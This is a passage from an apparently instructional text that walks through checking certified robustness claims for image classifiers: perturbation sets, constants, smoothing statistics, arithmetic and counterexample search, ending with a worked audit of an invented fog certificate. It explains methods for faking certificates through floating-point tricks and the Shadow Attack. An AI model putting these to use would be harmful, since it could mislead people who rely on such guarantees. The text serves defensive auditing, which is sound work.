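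## Checking what a reported certificate covers

Many of the faulty guarantees described so far had a correct theorem, but the perturbation set, a constant, the deployed system or the code was wrong. A reviewer can check these in a fixed order, starting with the set, because testing a claim requires knowing which inputs it covers.

### 1. Write the certified set in input space

To check what a certificate covers, a reader needs to know which images the certified set contains and in how many independent directions it extends. An l_2 ball around a 32 × 32 colour image extends in all 3,072 dimensions. The rotations of an image form a one-dimensional curve, and Niazi and colleagues' ellipsoids have at most 500 dimensions out of 150,528. Knowing that the set has a large volume isn't enough, because the volume can come from directions that no attacker would use.

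The typical mistake is to present a certificate for a low-dimensional set of images as protection against arbitrary changes. A reader can check for this by changing one pixel by one grey level and seeing whether the new image is still in the set. It almost never is when the set is a curve of rotated images or a surface of images with generated fog.

The norm of a reported radius also matters, because converting to another norm can shrink the radius. Cullen and colleagues state that an l_p radius r guarantees an l_q radius of r if q is below p, but only r·n^(1/q − 1/p) if q is above p. The second case includes the √n loss from l_2 to l_∞ described earlier, which cuts the running example's radius of 1.16 to 0.021, below the common attack budget of 8/255.

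### 2. Sort the constants

A reader can check what a certificate covers by marking each number in the proof as proved, bounded statistically (like p_A in smoothing) or only measured. If even one constant is only measured, the whole radius is an estimate.

Some measured constants can be mistaken for proved ones. The Lipschitz constant of a matrix M is its largest singular value, which software often computes by power iteration. This method repeatedly multiplies a random vector v by MᵀM, then reports ‖Mv‖/‖v‖. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, point out that this ratio approaches the constant from below, so the resulting radius can be too large. For diag(2, 0.5), whose constant is 2, the ratio starts at 1.46 for v = (1, 1) and reaches 1.996 after one multiplication, but it stays at 0.5 if v starts at (0, 1).

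Gram iteration approaches the constant from above. It replaces M with MᵀM k times, takes the Frobenius norm of the result, and then takes the 2^k-th root of that norm. For the same matrix, k = 0, 1 and 2 give 2.06, 2.002 and 2.000004. Apart from rounding error, the result is a valid upper bound for every k.

### 3. Compare the deployed classifier with the certified one

What a certificate covers depends on where noise is added between the camera and the label. Every step after the noise is part of the base classifier, and the smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier. Steps before the noise can change the radius. Suppose a system enlarges a 32 × 32 image to 224 × 224 by repeating each pixel in a 7 × 7 block, and then adds noise. Enlarging multiplies l_2 distances by 7, so a certified radius of 1.16 on the large image is only 0.17 on the original. Clipping never increases the l_2 distance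 between two images, so an l_2 certificate remains valid, but clipping breaks the composition rule that brightness certificates rely on.

The classifier must also stay the same from one input to the next. This condition fails if the noise covariance is chosen separately for each input, or if the base classifier's output depends on earlier calls. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the example of a function that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 afterwards. A more likely case is a network accidentally left in training mode, where normalisation layers make each output depend on the other images in the batch.

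Deployed systems often use fewer noisy copies than the certifier. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify an image but 0.15 seconds to predict a label from 100 copies. With σ = 0.25, the prediction procedure abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies and 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can't change the smoothed classifier's label but may push the vote close enough to a tie to force an abstention. If abstaining would cause problems, the reviewer should count it as a failure.

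### 4. Check the statistics

Even if all n noisy copies receive the same label, the true probability p of that label may be below 1, because n copies agree with probability pⁿ. The lower confidence bound is the p at which pⁿ equals the failure probability α. So p_A can't exceed α^(1/n), and the radius can't exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For α = 0.001:

| Noisy copies | Largest possible p_A | Largest radius | Largest radius with σ = 0.5 |
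|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |

The running certificate, with p_A = 0.99 and a radius of 1.16, needs at least 688 copies even if they all agree. A reported radius above the limit set by the number of copies is a mistake, and a likely cause is using the raw share of votes instead of its lower bound. If many images have exactly the largest possible radius, the number of copies limits the result more than the classifier does.

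The samples that bound p_A must be drawn separately from those that selected the label, because reusing them favours labels that did well by chance. α applies to each image separately, so on 10,000 test images a procedure with α = 0.001 may produce about ten false radii.

A small difference in certified accuracy between two methods can come from the choice of test images or the training seed. A certified accuracy of 50% on 500 test images has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) finds that retraining with a different random seed changes certified robustness by more than most published improvements. Seeds that did well on one test set did not always do well on a second. A two-point gain from a single training run is therefore weak evidence of a better method.

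### 5. Check the arithmetic

Computers round numbers, which can make a smoothing certificate false. Voráček and Hein built a one-pixel classifier that exploits this. It subtracts a fixed value a from its input x, adds a back, and returns 1 if the result is exactly x. The result is nearly always x if x was produced by adding noise to a, but often isn't if the noise was added to a different pixel value.

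With σ = 0.5, essentially all of 100,000 noisy copies of the pixel a = 210/255 received label 1. The standard procedure certified a radius of 1.9 around this pixel, and a cruder bound gave 1.26. But a black pixel is only 0.82 away, and just 46% of its noisy copies received label 1. Extending the trick to whole images gives 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although each has an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest supplier could use such a classifier to fake certificates on a leaked test set.

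The remedy is to round each noisy image to a fixed grid and to draw the rounded noise directly, using random integers and accurately computed probabilities. Rounding then becomes part of the certified classifier. On CIFAR-10 this took 9.87 seconds per image, compared with 9.82 for the usual method, when the same noise was reused for every image. Certified accuracy hardly changed for the ordinary networks tested, but the one-pixel classifier's radius fell to 0.6, which no longer reaches the black pixel.

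Deterministic certificates can also be wrong because of arithmetic problems. Tobler and colleagues examined a Lipschitz certifier by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson that added 10⁻⁹ to vector lengths to avoid dividing by zero. When weights are very small, this makes the computed Lipschitz constant too small. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an ordinary MNIST network while doubling those in the next, which leaves the network's output essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported 98.42% certified accuracy at radius 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. A reviewer can rescale layers in the same way, and if the certified radii grow, the code has a bug.

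Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and used exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. On a robustly trained MNIST network, it certified 95.74% of test images at radius 0.3, almost as many as the 95.76% certified by the unverified code. Computing the safe bounds took 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. The proof still doesn't cover rounding errors in a deployed network, because it treats the network's own calculations as exact.

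### 6. Attack inside the set

A single image in the certified set refutes the certificate if the classifier gives it a different label from the original image. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) contrasts this with measured robust accuracy, which one adversarial example can't refute because the figure already allows for failures.

The search for counterexamples should vary the perturbation set's own parameters, such as angles or latent codes, and run each resulting image through the deployed system. For a smoothed classifier, a counterexample is an image on which another label wins the vote, so confirming one takes many fresh noise samples. One refuted certificate in a thousand may be a chance failure within the allowed failure probability α, but several in a few hundred point to an error in the method or the code.

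A failed attack does not show that a certificate is valid. The one-pixel classifier above returns only 0 or 1, so it gives a gradient attack no direction to follow, and the attack may fail even though the certificate is false.

Counterexamples also help to judge the perturbation set. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues looked at images that a leading verifier had reported as violations. By their counts, the network's new label was visually reasonable for 79 of 695 MNIST images and 35 of 615 CIFAR-10 images. (The paper prints a rate of 12.9% for MNIST, but these counts give 11.4%.) Such an image still refutes the certificate, but it may be better to shrink the set or accept two labels than to retrain the network.

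### 7. Test changes outside the set

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, looked for altered images that receive a wrong label with a large certified radius. Their Shadow Attack penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, large overall shifts in colour, and different changes to the three colour channels, but it does not limit the l_2 length of the change. The resulting change resembles soft shading. Against a smoothed classifier, the attack optimises the change over 400 noisy copies at once, so that most receive the same wrong label.

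On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.47 for natural images and 0.65 for altered ones. The altered images also had larger radii at the other three noise levels. On ImageNet, the averages were about equal at σ = 0.25, but at σ = 0.5 the average was 0.38 for altered images and 0.61 for natural ones. The ImageNet search tried only ten wrong labels, so a fuller search might find larger radii. The attack also worked against bound propagation. Across eight larger networks at an l_∞ radius of 8/255, an average of 28.8% of natural images were certified with the correct label, while 32.7% of altered images were certified with a wrong one.

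These results show that a large radius is not evidence that a label is correct or that an image is unaltered. They don't refute any certificate, as Ghiasi and colleagues say. If an altered image is mislabelled with a certified radius of 0.65, every image within 0.65 of it gets the same wrong label, so the correctly labelled original must be outside the range that the certificate covers. *MRCert* (2026) describes a related danger for defences against patch attacks, in which an attacker covers part of an image. If the classifier mislabels the clean image, the patched one can receive a certificate for a wrong label.

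A reviewer should measure accuracy on the changes expected in use, such as compression or poor light, and report it separately from certified accuracy.

### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Since attacked images can also receive certificates, they regard the absence of a certificate as the only reliable and actionable information. They add that a published radius can help an attacker by showing where not to search, so only trusted users should see it. They worry more about "security theater", in which people neglect other protections because they trust the word "guarantee".

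The best reply appeared two years earlier in *Is Certifying l_p Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, which defends l_p robustness as a minimum requirement and makes two claims about what certification adds.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy against every attacker who stays within the radius, because each correctly labelled, certified image keeps its label under attack. That label is still right as long as the change is too small to alter the true class. A system can also compute a certificate for every image it receives and abstain when it can't. If a received image is certified at radius r and the attacker moved it by at most r, the classifier gives the original image the same label. The system doesn't need to detect whether an attack took place.

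This answers the objection that a certificate doesn't show whether an image is clean or attacked, because within the radius the label is the same either way. It doesn't help against an attacker who exceeds the radius, as Ghiasi and colleagues did. The second claim also requires the symmetry that pixel balls have but interpolated rotations and most generated sets lack. Neither paper measures how users interpret certificates, so the part of the dispute about security theater remains open.

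### Proxy certificates and guarantees on average

The failure limit α of a smoothing certificate applies to every image, however unusual. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace it with a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over images. Their proxy certificate is much cheaper to run:

1. Collect a few hundred unlabelled images from the source that the system will face, and run the full smoothing certificate on each.
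2. Add noise once to each image and record the network's confidence.
3. Set a confidence threshold that few of the uncertified images exceed.
4. In use, accept a prediction if one noisy copy of the received image exceeds the threshold.

The guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of inputs are both accepted and mislabelled because of an attack within radius r. ("Mislabelled" here means given a different label from the clean image, which may itself have the wrong one.)

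An attacker can also raise an image's chance of acceptance, so the limit in step 3 has to be stricter than 5%. The limit is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). For σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% at r = 0.14 and 0.08% at r = 0.75. As a safety margin, the calculation adds one imaginary error to those found in the calibration images, so meeting the 0.08% limit takes about 1,200 images. The experiments used 200 to 500, which explains why the basic version has no result at r = 0.75.

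On ImageNet at r = 0.14, full smoothing used 2,000 network runs per image and certified 70.1% of images. The proxy accepted 56.1% using 51 runs per image, 50 of them to find the label. Its measured false acceptance rate was 2.3%. The gap was wider at r = 0.5, where full smoothing certified 54.7% of images and the proxy accepted 29.0%.

The 5% limit applies to all inputs, including those the proxy rejects. If the proxy accepts 56.1% of inputs, up to 8.9% of the accepted predictions could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The rate can also exceed 5% for a rare class, after a change in the type of images, or for an unlucky calibration set. An attacker who can choose the starting photograph may look for images on which the proxy fails and submit them repeatedly. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses that tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the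 full certificate.

### The procedure applied to an invented report

Suppose a supplier describes a road-sign classifier as "certified against fog, with 82% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 and a pixel radius of 0.25". A generator adds fog to a clean 32 × 32 colour image according to a code of two numbers. The certifier adds noise with σ = 0.5 to the code, classifies 100 generated images and takes the majority vote, with α = 0.001. The test set has 200 images.

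1. **Set.** It contains the foggy images generated from codes within 1.0 of the starting code. They form a two-dimensional sheet in a space of 3,072 dimensions, which excludes nearly all single-pixel changes.
2. **Constants.** The pixel radius relies on a lower distortion constant of 0.25, measured on 10,000 pairs of codes. Even a proved constant would cover only generated images, so the reviewer strikes out the pixel claim.
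3. **Deployed classifier.** The camera supplies photographs that are already foggy, and the system adds generated fog on top. The certificate concerns votes computed from the clean image, so it doesn't cover the system's predictions on the road.
4. **Statistics.** With 100 samples the radius can't exceed 0.75, so the claim at 1.0 is impossible. The supplier had used raw vote shares. For 98 votes out of 100 this gives a radius of 1.03, but the lower bound on the probability is 0.893 and the correct radius is 0.62. A new run with 10,000 samples certifies 122 of the 200 images at radius 1.0, or 61%, with a margin of error of about 7 points.
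5. **Arithmetic.** The codes are real numbers, not pixel values on a fixed grid, so Voráček and Hein's simplest remedy doesn't apply directly. The reviewer records rounding as an unresolved assumption.
6. **Attack inside the set.** Among the 164 images in the original claim, a search finds 12 with a code inside the radius at which another label clearly wins the vote. Those 12 certificates are false. The search finds no counterexample for the 122 images certified in the new run, which doesn't prove that their certificates are right.
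7. **Changes outside the set.** The deployed system correctly labels 213 of 300 real photographs taken in fog, or 71%.

The reviewer replaces the supplier's claim with a narrower one: "For 61% of 200 clean test images, the vote computed from the clean image gives the correct label for every generated fog code within 1.0. The chance of error is at most 0.1% per image, assuming exact arithmetic." The reviewer lists the 71% on real fog separately, as measured accuracy with no certificate.
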